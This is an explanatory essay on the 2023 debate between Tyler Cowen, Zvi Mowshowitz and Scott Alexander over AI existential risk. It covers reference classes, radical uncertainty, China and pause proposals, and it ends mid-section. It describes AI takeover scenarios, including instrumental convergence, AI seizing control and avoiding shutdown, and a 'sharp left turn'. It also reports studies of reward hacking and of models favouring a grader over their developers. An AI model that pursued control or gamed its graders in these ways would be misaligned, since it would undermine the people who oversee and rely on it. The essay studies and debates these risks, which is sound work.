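# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 reply to Tyler Cowen on AI existential risk

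## Cowen's essay and its case for going ahead

On 27 March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen posted an essay arguing that nobody can foresee where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead and that society should go ahead with it. Within days the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the essay on his own blog and answered it passage by passage. The two disagreed about whether AI poses a serious existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what makes the future valuable.

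Cowen teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, chairs the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and has run the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. Mowshowitz was a champion player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. By 2023 he was writing long weekly surveys of AI news. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement centered on the forum LessWrong, whose members had been arguing about dangerous AI for more than a decade.

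AI had suddenly become a widely discussed subject. On 14 March OpenAI had announced GPT-4, a language model it described as having "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison 2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

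Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Roughly, the worriers fear that somebody will build AGI before anybody has solved alignment.

### The end of a quiet period

Cowen's (2023) *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* opens with the good fortune of living Americans and reaches the question of danger several paragraphs later. He writes that two conditions have held since a little before his birth in 1962: American hegemony over much of the world, with relative physical safety for Americans, and an absence of truly radical technological change. In his view, only people who remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam have known anything else, and the rest have lived in a bubble "outside of history".

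Cowen is certain that AI will now end the technological calm. American hegemony is also under strain, but on that he says only that much depends on Ukraine and Taiwan.

Cowen had argued since 2011 that American technology had reached a plateau. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, a September 2018 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that growth comes in spurts, each following a general-purpose technology, one that changes production across the whole economy. Fossil fuels and machines together set off the great spurt that began in the nineteenth century and brought cars, planes, electricity and powerful factories. After that, cars only got so much better, and another spurt would need a new breakthrough. He guessed that it might involve the internet and AI, but thought they had not quite arrived. In the 2023 essay he announced, among other things, that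 the breakthrough had come.

Cowen thinks hardly anyone is ready to live in "moving" history, which he expects to panic many people, disorient the rest and greatly change people's fortunes, for better or worse. He regards nearly all the reactions to AI he sees, optimistic and pessimistic, as "copes", or ways of managing one's own unease. His example of an extreme pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Cowen himself thinks the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He concedes that the absolute amount of bad disruption will be high, and he thinks the "chattering classes", people who write and comment for a living, will feel it most.

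### Nobody foresaw the printing press

Cowen then turns to history, using the printing press as his example. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. Along with other innovations, it also helped bring on the Wars of Religion and a bloody seventeenth century, and much later it spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen leaves open whether one can blame the press for those writings. He thinks anyone replaying world history would still choose the press without hesitation, because the alternative was poverty, squalor and more conquerors like Genghis Khan.

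Cowen is most struck by how little anyone foresaw of the changes that the printing press, fossil fuels and fire would bring. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but that nobody can predict the medium or long term, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yet in his view, going ahead turned out well in each of these cases. He illustrates this with a parody of someone who objects to fire because everything will burn and it could kill everyone. The objection describes a real danger, but humanity was still right to use fire.

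Cowen draws on the record of failed foresight to support a position he calls radical agnosticism. He argues that because nobody can foresee the medium- and long-term results of a transformative technology, every specific scenario is unlikely, including the catastrophic ones. He considers extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and says that its being on a par with other distant possibilities should not impress anyone very much. He assigns it no probability and declines to go through the worriers' reasoning to identify the step that fails. Arguing on their terms would concede that a chain of reasoning can reach that far into the future, which he denies.

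Cowen jokes about nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts that first appeared on LessWrong eleven years earlier. He leaves implicit the serious point that a long argument holds only if every part does, and that newly coined concepts have had little testing against anything that could show them to be wrong.

### Why long arguments turn dark

Cowen distrusts the reasoning that leads people to alarm about AI, as well as their conclusion. He writes that it distresses him to read of someone "arguing himself" or "arguing herself" into the belief that AI is a major existential concern. He thinks such reasoning is biased toward pessimism because destroying is easier than creating, and much easier to describe. To describe a good future from a blank slate, a person would have to explain how an enormous number of people, firms, laws and habits will keep working together. Nobody can do that,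 even for a society that will in fact hold together. Cowen describes the bad outcome in one word, "boom!" So the longer people reason this way, the more pessimistic they become, without learning anything new about the world. If Cowen is right, readers have grounds to discount a frightening argument even when they cannot refute it.

In the 2018 podcast, Cowen had described a similar case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it was easy to imagine terrorists sending small teams over the Mexican border every two or three weeks to shoot people in a famous shopping mall, but nothing like that happened. People who imagined this were overlooking how hard it may be to bring together people who are competent, motivated and coherent enough, with a base to operate from. In that case, he said, thinking about it more makes one a little more optimistic. The difference seems to be that he was asking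 what a disaster requires, while the person in the 2023 essay asks what a good future requires and finds no answer.

Cowen writes that at some point one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over, but he explains neither name. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that order emerges as they adjust to one another, without anyone designing it. On that view, a single thinker will always struggle to see how the future fits together, and that difficulty is little evidence that it won't. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. That argument supports Cowen against people who claim to know where AI is heading. Popper also distrusted historical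 prophecies and preferred small reforms whose mistakes people can find and correct.

### No stasis on the table

Agnosticism by itself does not tell anyone to build AI, and Cowen raises the difficulty himself. Would you step into a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land? (He was not answering the pause letter, which the essay never mentions. The letter bears the date 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) puts the signing by Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and hundreds of others on 29 March, two days after Cowen posted.)

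Cowen answers that asking whether to go ahead with AI assumes there is a safe alternative. In his view, the old calm is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so everyone will face radical uncertainty, probably soon. The right question is therefore whether people get something in return for facing it. With AI they might, but if they do nothing, they re-enter history anyway and quite possibly gain nothing. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the calm is ending regardless. If it could continue, a person who knew nothing about the long run might sensibly choose to stay in it.

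Cowen had reasoned in much the same way about nuclear weapons. He told the interviewer in 2018 that even if we knew a society like Tolkien's hobbits' would survive and ours would destroy itself, he would not try to build the hobbit society. Only brutal totalitarians could bring it about, he argued, and the attempt might hasten the war. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car", he said. He thought we had a better chance if we made the dangerous technology safer while continuing on our present course.

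Cowen writes only briefly about AI's benefits. He says that making intelligence more freely available can do immense good and help with other existential risks. He gives no examples of either, though in the podcast he had warned that slow growth would weaken the science that might protect the world from an asteroid. He says more about geopolitics, arguing that Americans lead in AI and that the technology could extend American hegemony "just a bit more", which he considers critically important. Hegemony is one of his two conditions, so AI might prolong that one while ending the other. If America waits, he says, it will get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of a negotiated slowdown among countries that cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He was already pessimistic about international cooperation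 in 2018, when he dismissed world government because even the European Union could barely hold together, though he also found it remarkable how much countries had cooperated over nuclear weapons.

Cowen's last reason concerns national character. He asks what kind of civilization turns away from the challenge of more intelligence, and suggests that a society without the confidence to face it might perish under its current leadership, with or without AI. He argues that Americans designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralized society so that they could go ahead in cases like this, and that they have already done so with AI. He thinks this becomes more obvious the longer the historical perspective one takes.

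Cowen still favors constructive work on alignment, as he favors work to improve any other technology. He has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, a grant program he started in 2018 for projects too odd or too small for the large foundations. He supports this work as a way to improve AI while development continues, but does not make its success a condition for continuing.

### *Stubborn Attachments*

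Mowshowitz read the essay as an application of Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. The essay does not name the book, though it opens with a reference to "several of my books".

Cowen (2019) summarized his argument for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argues that a society should hold stubbornly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, and be modest about most other questions. Growth matters so much because it compounds. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standard of Mexico. Two extra points of growth a year leave income three times as high after about 55 years. Since Cowen holds that the well-being of future people should not count for less because they live later, he thinks gains of this size outweigh most other considerations, though rights limit what a society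 may do to achieve them.

Cowen's humility comes from how the consequences of an act spread. In the 2018 podcast, he said that stopping at a traffic light shifts the timing of people's days, and so affects which children they conceive and the later history of the world. Someone who judges acts by their results might despair of judging anything. Cowen's answer is to pursue growth, a goal whose expected value is large enough to stand above this "froth" of uncertainty. He also recommends investing in good institutions, which are likely to help in many different futures even though nobody can foresee the details.

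Like the AI essay, the book argues that long-run forecasts are hopeless, so we should back the broad thing that has made life better before. But the word "sustainable" is important in the book. Early drafts had much more on existential risk, and Cowen told his interviewer that he cut the material because other authors had covered it, but he did not repudiate any of it. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (Cowen, 2019), he put special weight on the costs of extinction and said he would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the whole galaxy at odds of 51 to 49.

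When asked in 2018 about the genetic redesign of human beings, Cowen said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He reasoned that if our present course is tolerable by the standards of the past, a major new event is probably more a cause for worry than for cheering. He added that regulation would probably not hold and that people would end up doing whatever they could do. His AI essay expresses the same agnosticism and sense of inevitability, but it is much more cheerful.

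The essay reached readers beyond economics blogs. Smith (2023), an economics blogger, called it very good the day after it appeared, but strongly disagreed with one of its premises. In early May the online magazine The Free Press republished it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). That same week Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and warned against scaling the technology up further. The magazine's editor introduced Cowen's piece as the best essay she had read on the subject. The new version defined AGI as AI so good that it is "indistinguishable from human intelligence". Mowshowitz, whose reply had been online for more than a month, was worried about AI more powerful than that.

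## Mowshowitz's reply and its main argument

Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen about nearly every technology except very powerful AI. Both want faster economic growth and less regulation, and both think people fret too much about who gains and who loses along the way. Mowshowitz accepts that the printing press was good, and says the same of fire, the wheel, gunpowder, the steam engine and almost everything else people have invented in the past 10,000 years. He even thinks that most of the technologies societies managed to stop or slow would have done good. His exceptions include bioweapons, surplus nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. (Television, crack cocaine and American cheese are on his list of possible mistakes.)

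He treated the AI of early 2023 the same way. He expected great things of GPT-4 and thought its direct risks were fully acceptable, even with plug-ins, which let it use other software, but he worried about the AI that would follow. He thinks that past some threshold of intelligence and power, AI is no longer only a tool, and we can no longer infer much about it from the good record of past tools. He does not say where the threshold lies.

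Mowshowitz ends his reply with five disagreements with Cowen. He considers the narrow scenarios, in which AI causes catastrophe through specific steps, much more likely than Cowen does. He thinks most other futures with very powerful AI are bad too, while Cowen seems to presume that most of them work out. He believes people can usefully predict some things beyond the short term. He does not accept that competition with China has already settled whether to go ahead with AI. He also denies that Americans of his generation have been living outside history.

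### The robust argument

Mowshowitz rests his case mainly on the claim that most futures with very powerful AI are bad. He calls this claim robust, because a reader can throw out many of the details and still reach it. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. People will build AI that is smarter than they are, works faster and can copy itself.
2. Somebody will point some of that AI at an ambitious, open-ended goal.
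3. For most such goals, the most reliable way to succeed is to take control of the future, and AI of this kind will be able to do it.
4. Control therefore passes from people to AI by default, and preventing that is very hard.
5. Most futures that human values do not steer are bad by human values.

In his essay, Cowen does not dispute that AI is becoming more capable or that people are willing to give it goals. Some researchers hoped to build powerful AI that would only answer questions. Mowshowitz thinks human behavior rules this out, because people were already writing programs to turn GPT into an agent, a system that acts on its own toward a goal.

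The claim about control is known in the field as instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a system has, it can usually achieve more of it with more money and computing power, and if nobody can switch it off. These things would help an AI told to cure a disease as well as one told to make a company rich. Mowshowitz thinks we can see where this leads without elaborate forecasting. Early in the Industrial Revolution, he says, someone could have guessed that the people who mastered industry would dominate the globe, and that much of what they did not value would disappear. His other example is the "grabby aliens" of Cowen's colleague Robin Hanson, hypothetical civilizations that spread rapidly through space. If they arrived tomorrow and did not care about us, he argues, we would die, and we don't need a detailed scenario to know that. He says his confidence in his model of AI risk is a little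 lower than his confidence in the law that higher prices reduce the quantity people buy, but "not that different".

The argument depends on the words "by default", because the bad outcome would not follow if people could reliably make such a system pursue their goals, or stop it when it went wrong. Mowshowitz writes that he and others have explained in great detail why this is so difficult, but he treats that detail as beyond the scope of the reply. He also expects the safety methods that work now to fail suddenly "at exactly the worst possible time", and calls this a fact about the physical world without arguing for it. A reader with no view on how hard alignment is will have to form one from the kind of long LessWrong argument that Cowen made fun of.

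Mowshowitz has two reasons for thinking that most unsteered futures are bad. One is that only a few of all the possible arrangements of matter, or of all the possible minds, would produce anything people value. Someone who knew nothing about what was coming should therefore expect a bad result, he argues, so Cowen's radical agnosticism counts against Cowen's own position.

The other reason concerns why things have gone so well so far. Mowshowitz did not recognize his own reasoning in Cowen's account of why long arguments about AI turn gloomy. He thinks creation has usually won over destruction because people, the only strong intelligence around, were mostly working for it, and their tools had no aims of their own. A powerful AI with different aims would end that arrangement. Mowshowitz disagrees with readers who may not mind if something intelligent and complex replaces humanity, and he warns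 that the replacement might not be very intelligent or complex.

### Doing without the detailed stories

In a typical narrow scenario, an AI improves its own design, its abilities leap ahead while its safety training fails to carry over (a "sharp left turn"), and it defeats humanity before anyone realizes there is a conflict. Mowshowitz takes such scenarios seriously and thinks something like them is the natural outcome, but he says his worry doesn't depend on them. He argues that even if AI never learns to improve itself, people may still make it smarter and faster than they are. If the first powerful system is not an agent, somebody will build one that is. Each step can happen in several ways, so blocking one of them would not keep us safe. One reader of his blog found this argument much more persuasive than the lists of scenarios in most writing on the subject.

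The argument is still a chain of the kind Cowen distrusts. If a reader gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Having several routes to a step makes that step more likely, but the argument still needs all five claims to hold.

The robust argument is also less separate from the narrow scenarios than Mowshowitz suggests. He lists instrumental convergence and "orthogonality", the idea that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, as ingredients of those scenarios, but the robust argument depends on both too. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence will therefore reject much of the robust argument along with the scenarios.

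### Fire and Prometheus

Cowen had offered fire as a technology whose effects nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz answers that the details were unforeseeable but that a broad forecast would have done well: people will harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and increasingly destroy what other animals value. That forecast leaves out details such as cars and cities, but it covers who ends up in control and what fire would mean for other animals. Cowen is right that fire made people better off, but Mowshowitz thinks that with AI we are in the position of the animals.

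He finds the same forecast in the myth of Prometheus. In the version he learned, the gods forbid people to have fire because people will use it to improve themselves and displace the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans. Prometheus gives people fire anyway, and the gods turn out to have been right to worry.

The fire example is weak evidence that anyone can foresee such things. Nobody wrote down a forecast when people first tamed fire, and the Greeks told their story hundreds of thousands of years later, when the result was plain. In Hesiod, the oldest surviving source, Zeus withholds fire because he is angry about a trick, and shows no fear of losing his place to human beings. The example better illustrates how a forecast can be vague about nearly everything and still get the important thing right.

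Mowshowitz also asks whether the gods would have liked what people made of the world. He says they would have, partly because people invented the gods and so gave them human values. That supports his opponents a little, because developers train AI largely on human writing, and it might share some of our values for a similar reason.

### Have we been living in history?

Mowshowitz doubts that Americans have spent their lives in a bubble. He says that in his lifetime people went from rotary telephones and almost no computers to spending most of the day on phones and computers, and he asks how much of human history moved faster.

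His main example is March 2020, when Covid shut down ordinary life. He asked GPT-4 how many times life had changed so much so quickly, and it answered zero, naming the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and the Second World War as cases that fell short. A language model's opinion is weak historical evidence, but his point is about speed, and he agrees that those three had far larger long-run effects. He thinks almost all the changes Covid brought were for the worse and that people coped badly. The printing press changed life slowly by comparison, and most Europeans who lived between its arrival around 1440 and the Reformation could have gone their whole lives without noticing much. He also doubts that American hegemony keeps him safe, since life is very safe in many other countries.

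Readers of his blog took both sides. One thought Cowen's view came from his job, since a professor's work had changed little in a century and AI was the first technology that might replace him. Another defended Cowen, arguing that phones and the internet grew out of big ideas from about 1920 to 1970, such as quantum mechanics, and that nothing comparable has come along since.

The defense seems closer to what Cowen meant. Covid was a disease, so it doesn't refute his claim that technological change has been slow, but it does count against his picture of people who have never known upheaval. If the calm was less complete than he suggests, and most people survived the interruptions, then the end of that calm is a weaker reason to go ahead with AI and accept a risk of ruin.

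When Cowen asks what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, Mowshowitz replies curtly, "The kind of civilization that wants to survive." He would be delighted to make people or their children more intelligent, but he objects to building alien minds that nobody knows how to control. He also does not want a society so keen to look confident that it commits suicide. Neither man's rhetoric settles much here. Cowen treats AI as more intelligence for us, while Mowshowitz treats it as a rival, and choosing between these views requires returning to the robust argument.

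### Objections

People who reject the argument do not all reject the same part of it. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of reasons not to worry, separates people who think AI will be unable to take over from people who think it will not want to. It cites a British poll of the general public in which, among those who put the risk below 1%, 34% doubted that AI could defeat humanity and 35% doubted that it would want to. (Rather more, 61%, expected civilization to be destroyed by something else first.)

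The argument that most possible minds would be bad for us has an obvious weakness, because developers do not pick a mind at random. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them toward behavior people approve of. The results may be strange, but they come from a small and rather human-like subset of possible minds. Mowshowitz's reply does not address this. He could say that a system can imitate human writing without having human values, and that later stages of training reward success rather than resemblance to people. One has to study training, rather than count possible minds, to find out how far a mind can drift from the human writing it was trained on.

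Seeking control is also only a tendency. Mowshowitz writes that taking control is the best way to achieve a goal "maximally and maximally reliably", but many goals don't require that. An AI that only wants to deliver a decent report by Friday has little reason to take over the world, and one that might fail and lose everything has a reason not to try. The *Taxonomy* lists other ways a takeover might be avoided. People may spot a system with bad goals early and reprogram it, or many AIs may appear at about the same time and keep to existing laws and property rights because it suits them. Mowshowitz answers the point about modest goals by saying that people will give AIs ambitious ones anyway. That seems right, but an ambitious AI would also have to be strong enough to beat everyone else, including the other AIs.

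One reader asked why intelligence should lead to domination. When somebody pointed to what people have done to animals, the reader answered that dolphins have not wiped out shrimp and monkeys have not wiped out lions. Someone replied that dolphins could not exterminate shrimp even if they wanted to, because a species needs a certain level of intelligence to do so. Another reader noted that foragers caused most of the human-driven extinctions of large mammals without knowing it or even having a concept of extinction, so indifference may be enough to wipe out a species. However, humans are the only species above the intelligence threshold, and it is hard to generalize from one case.

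Readers also asked whether a future in which AI took the galaxy but mostly left people alone would count as bad. The answer in the comments was that if humans kept the solar system, this would be orders of magnitude worse than the best alternatives but still better than never building AI. It would still count as an existential catastrophe, even though people survived. The claim that "most outcomes are existentially bad" therefore covers some outcomes that many people would happily accept, and is easier to defend than the claim that "most outcomes kill everyone".

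Mowshowitz said that doom was not 99% certain but was not a distant possibility either, and one reader called this "entirely vibes-based". The reader asked whether he would have wanted to halt computing research in the mid-twentieth century, when many computer scientists thought that symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, might lead to superintelligence. The answer was that halting all computing would have made sense only in extreme circumstances, but halting symbolic AI would have been right if it seemed likely to produce superintelligence. This did not address the reader's complaint about the probability.

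Another reader thought the argument made too few testable predictions. This reader had taken earlier warnings to mean that AI would rapidly improve itself once it reached human level, and wrote that "GPT-4 seems pretty damn smart", so "why aren't I dead yet?" The argument doesn't depend on any particular story being right, which also makes it hard to test.

Mowshowitz has since given a figure, 70% as of September 2025. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reported that Mowshowitz's estimate had, if anything, risen slightly since their previous conversation. One reason was that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding results, appeared to make models less aligned.

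### An optimist and the later evidence

In the comments on LessWrong, one reader agreed with Mowshowitz that AGI is unlike earlier technologies but put the chance of doom at only 0.1 to 10%. The reader argued that developers can train a system offline, on batches of data they choose themselves. Because the system doesn't control what it learns, it has no incentive to manipulate people's values or fake good behavior. People and animals learn online, by acting and seeing what happens, so they select much of their own experience. If developers don't need to copy that process, the reader argued, much of the danger disappears. The reader recommended pretraining from human feedback, which builds human preferences into the first stage of training instead of correcting the model afterward.

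Other readers were unconvinced. One expected many of the future gains to come from reinforcement learning on open-ended problems, where the safety of offline learning would no longer apply, and added that people would try hard to break any safe model's safeguards. Another said that a well-behaved first AGI might not be able to stop someone from building a dangerous one soon after. The optimist answered that enough offline learning beforehand would keep a system safe during the online phase, and argued that if alignment was achievable and the only remaining question was whether it would last, almost all the value was already secured.

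The discussion turned to whether reinforcement learning could work outside games. A skeptic pointed out that computers can play Go against themselves and score every game, but nobody can score a novel that way. Somebody suggested programming, where a computer can check whether the code runs faster and still gives the right output. Programming later became one of the main uses of reinforcement learning.

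In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They taught the models that the grader scoring their work wanted one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more, which supports the worry that training can make a model diverge from what its makers intend even if it was first trained on human writing. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* suggests a limit to this worry, since models can learn to cheat on their tasks without becoming broadly malicious. It remains open whether a model that pleases its grader wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and whether a much more capable model would try to take control.

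## Does uncertainty argue for going ahead?

Two of the five disagreements matter most for deciding whether to take Cowen's advice. He thinks that nobody can predict where AI leads beyond the short term, and that holding back would not keep anyone safe. He could be wrong about prediction and still right about holding back, because people may foresee a danger they cannot avoid.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

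Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, answered Cowen soon after Mowshowitz did. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he summarized Cowen's essay as arguing that we have no idea how AI will go, and therefore it will be fine. He called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Alexander objected to the reasoning even though he expected things to turn out all right, putting the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%.

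Alexander wanted to answer the strongest version of Cowen's case but had trouble working out what it was, so he considered three possibilities. Cowen may have meant that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should keep our estimate very low unless we have strong evidence. He may have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred ways the future could go, which makes it about 1% likely. Or he may have thought that an unproven danger has zero probability.

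To test these arguments, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, with no record of earlier starships to consult. The aliens might want to share their technology, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. With enough possibilities on the list, the chance that they kill everyone falls to 1%, and a longer list could bring it below half a percent. Nobody would find this reassuring. Nor would a lack of proof that the aliens were dangerous reassure anyone. Alexander recalls doctors dismissing the worry that the new coronavirus could spread between people because there was "no evidence" for it, when nobody had yet studied the question.

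Cowen replied within days. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks*, posted on 30 March 2023, already links to his reply, and Mowshowitz quoted it in his weekly survey, *AI 6 Agents of Change*. Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He complained that it ignored China and the point that all this is happening anyway, and that it neglected historical reasoning, Hayek and "Knightian uncertainty". The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot give odds at all. Alexander replied, and noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that some of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen's essay.

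Cowen's complaint is partly fair. Alexander's quotations omit everything Cowen says about stasis, American hegemony and China, where he gives most of his reasons for going ahead. Someone who thinks the alternatives are just as uncertain is not saying that AI will be fine. The version about proof doesn't fit Cowen well either. He complained on Marginal Revolution (2023) that April that the worriers had no refereed formal model, but granted that this did not make their claims wrong.

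The version about many possible outcomes fits Cowen much better. He wrote that existential risk is a distant possibility, like every other future, but his reply does not explain how he knows. Appealing to Knightian uncertainty makes this harder to defend, since a person who cannot give odds cannot call something distant. Alexander asked whether "distant possibility" meant 33%, 1%, or the 5 to 10% that a survey had found to be the typical AI researcher's estimate. He suspected Cowen of wanting a phrase that implied both "more than zero" and "don't worry about it".

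### Counting outcomes

Suppose a person knows nothing about AI and gives every outcome on a list the same chance. If the list has 100 outcomes and extinction is one of them, extinction gets 1%. If the list has only "extinction" and "survival", extinction gets 50%, even though the person has learned nothing more about AI. So we cannot work out how likely a catastrophe is from ignorance alone. We need some reason to prefer one list to another, and that requires knowing something about AI.

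Alexander makes nearly the same point. He imagines aliens whose religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and asks whether this should count as one scenario in the same way as "the aliens want to study us". But he then says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?"

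This default runs into the same trouble. If I know only that a stranger owns a car, I might give a 50% chance to its being red, another 50% to blue and another 50% to white, which adds up to 150%. Alexander could answer that anyone who knows about colors is not totally uncertain. That is true, but nobody is totally uncertain about AI either, so the default doesn't apply to it. He is on firmer ground when he says that any other figure needs a specific case behind it. (His own 33% needs one too, and in this post he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.)

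Mowshowitz's appeal to "most possible arrangements of matter" has the same weakness. Most possible arrangements of the things in a kitchen are not dinner, but people still eat because somebody cooks. His case is slightly stronger if his count of possible minds also points to a bad outcome, but both counts leave out the process that will produce the actual future. He thinks, roughly, that AI will soon take over that process from humans. His pessimism has to rest on that view, and the counting adds very little.

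### Which past cases count

When Cowen compares AI with fire and the printing press, he is choosing a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one. Alexander shows how easily an opponent can choose another. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. But about a dozen times a species like ours has given rise to a more intelligent one, as Australopithecus did to *Homo habilis*, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the rate is about 100%. Rationalists call trading reference classes in this way "reference class tennis" and advise against doing it at all.

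Alexander's second class is the weaker of the two, because *Australopithecus* did not build *Homo habilis*, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not suffered the fate people fear from AI. A reader on Astral Codex Ten added that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily control or destroy the mice around them. The reader thought human intelligence differs in kind from other animals' intelligence, and that AI would be uniquely dangerous only if it differed in kind from ours. The reader saw no evidence that this was possible.

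*Further or Alternatively* sorts dangers by how they do harm. Fire, smallpox, hippos and asteroids are dangerous even when people leave them alone, while knives, opiates and grand pianos are dangerous only when somebody uses them badly. The author puts AI in the second group because computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation but had never asked their owners not to shut them down. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot started talking as if it had feelings, Microsoft stopped it.

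This argument is better than counting inventions because it is based on how AI behaves, and later behavior could prove it wrong. It already looks a little weaker than it did in 2023, because Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. That is still far from how a hippo behaves, but it also makes o3 different from a knife, which doesn't take sides.

Cowen's reference class may also give him a reason to worry. Inventions turned out well largely because people were good at overcoming problems. *Wizards and prophets of AI* concludes that the more you trust this ability, the more you should arguably worry about anything non-human acquiring it.

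### What survives of Cowen's argument

Cowen's distrust of long, untested chains of reasoning still holds, because it doesn't depend on counting. Discounting such chains heavily is good advice, and it weighs most against people who are nearly certain of doom.

But the discount has limits. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* treats the difficulty of prediction as a reason to avoid extreme confidence "in either direction". Suppose an argument concludes that AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. A skeptical reader gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, and assumes there is no risk if it is unsound. That still leaves a 9% risk. To get the risk down to 0.1%, the reader would have to give the argument about a 1 in 900 chance of being sound, which is a lot of confidence that it is wrong for someone who stresses how hard prediction is.

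Cowen also makes forecasts. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad over the medium and long term, which he says nobody can predict. He might answer that he is inferring a broad tendency from history, which is presumably part of what he means by historical reasoning. But Mowshowitz also relies on a broad tendency when he says that much more powerful things take over from much less powerful ones, so Cowen needs a reason to accept one and rule out the other.

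Someone who cannot estimate the odds might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favors caution, unless holding back could end just as badly.

### Boarding the plane

Cowen thinks uncertainty could argue for going ahead. He imagined someone refusing to board a plane that might be unable to land, and answered that the old stability was ending anyway. Mowshowitz says he would not board even if he were 90% confident that the plane could land. If told he would have to fly eventually, he would try to build a different plane. If told that everyone on Earth would have to board some plane one day, so it might as well be now, he would probably "get to work on airplane safety".

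Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen that the calm cannot last, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But they disagree about what follows from this. Mowshowitz argues that even if AI is certain to change everything, people can still influence how fast it arrives and how much safety work they do first.

Cowen's best answer came in his reply to Alexander, where he suggested that people can't make AI much safer until they see more progress. In April he added on Marginal Revolution that without progress there would be no real interest in safety. He has a point, since engineers learned a good deal about airplane safety from crashes. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He was glad people were turning GPT-4 into agents, because he wanted whatever could go wrong to go wrong quickly, while the damage would be fairly contained.

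Learning from failures works only while the failures stay small, so it is a good reason to experiment heavily with existing systems but a weaker reason to hurry toward much stronger ones. The pause letter made a similar distinction, since it called for stopping only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *AI 6 Agents of Change*, Mowshowitz guessed that at most three organizations could train such a system during the proposed six-month pause. He complained that Cowen, writing for Bloomberg, had worried about small projects that might be curing cancer, even though the pause would not have affected them.

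Cowen's Bloomberg piece also examined the game theory of a pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. Mowshowitz thought Cowen was writing as if rivals who face this choice repeatedly must always race. He objected that this theory proves far too much, and it would indeed rule out a lot of cooperation that actually happens.

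Alexander compared AI with climate change. Countries gained from burning coal, China would not stop, and national security officials had other priorities, but people kept trying and achieved quite a lot. Mowshowitz liked the comparison but thought humanity had been lucky that clean energy turned out to be competitive on price, and that safe AI might not be. The two problems also differ because a country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little whatever the others do, but if a single AI can cause a catastrophe, restraint by everyone except one builder may only delay it.

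Cowen also thought that campaigning for restraint could backfire. In his April posts he argued that American national security officials "own" the subject of existential risk, so the more people talk about doom, the more influence those officials gain over AI. He did not expect the worriers to like the result, and he called them "the greatest accelerationists". He quoted a LessWrong discussion in which rationalists suspected that their ideas had contributed substantially to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His warning is serious, but it is another medium-term forecast.

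### If China builds it first

Cowen called the China argument "all-critical". To illustrate it, Mowshowitz supposed a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead, though he explicitly does not endorse these figures.

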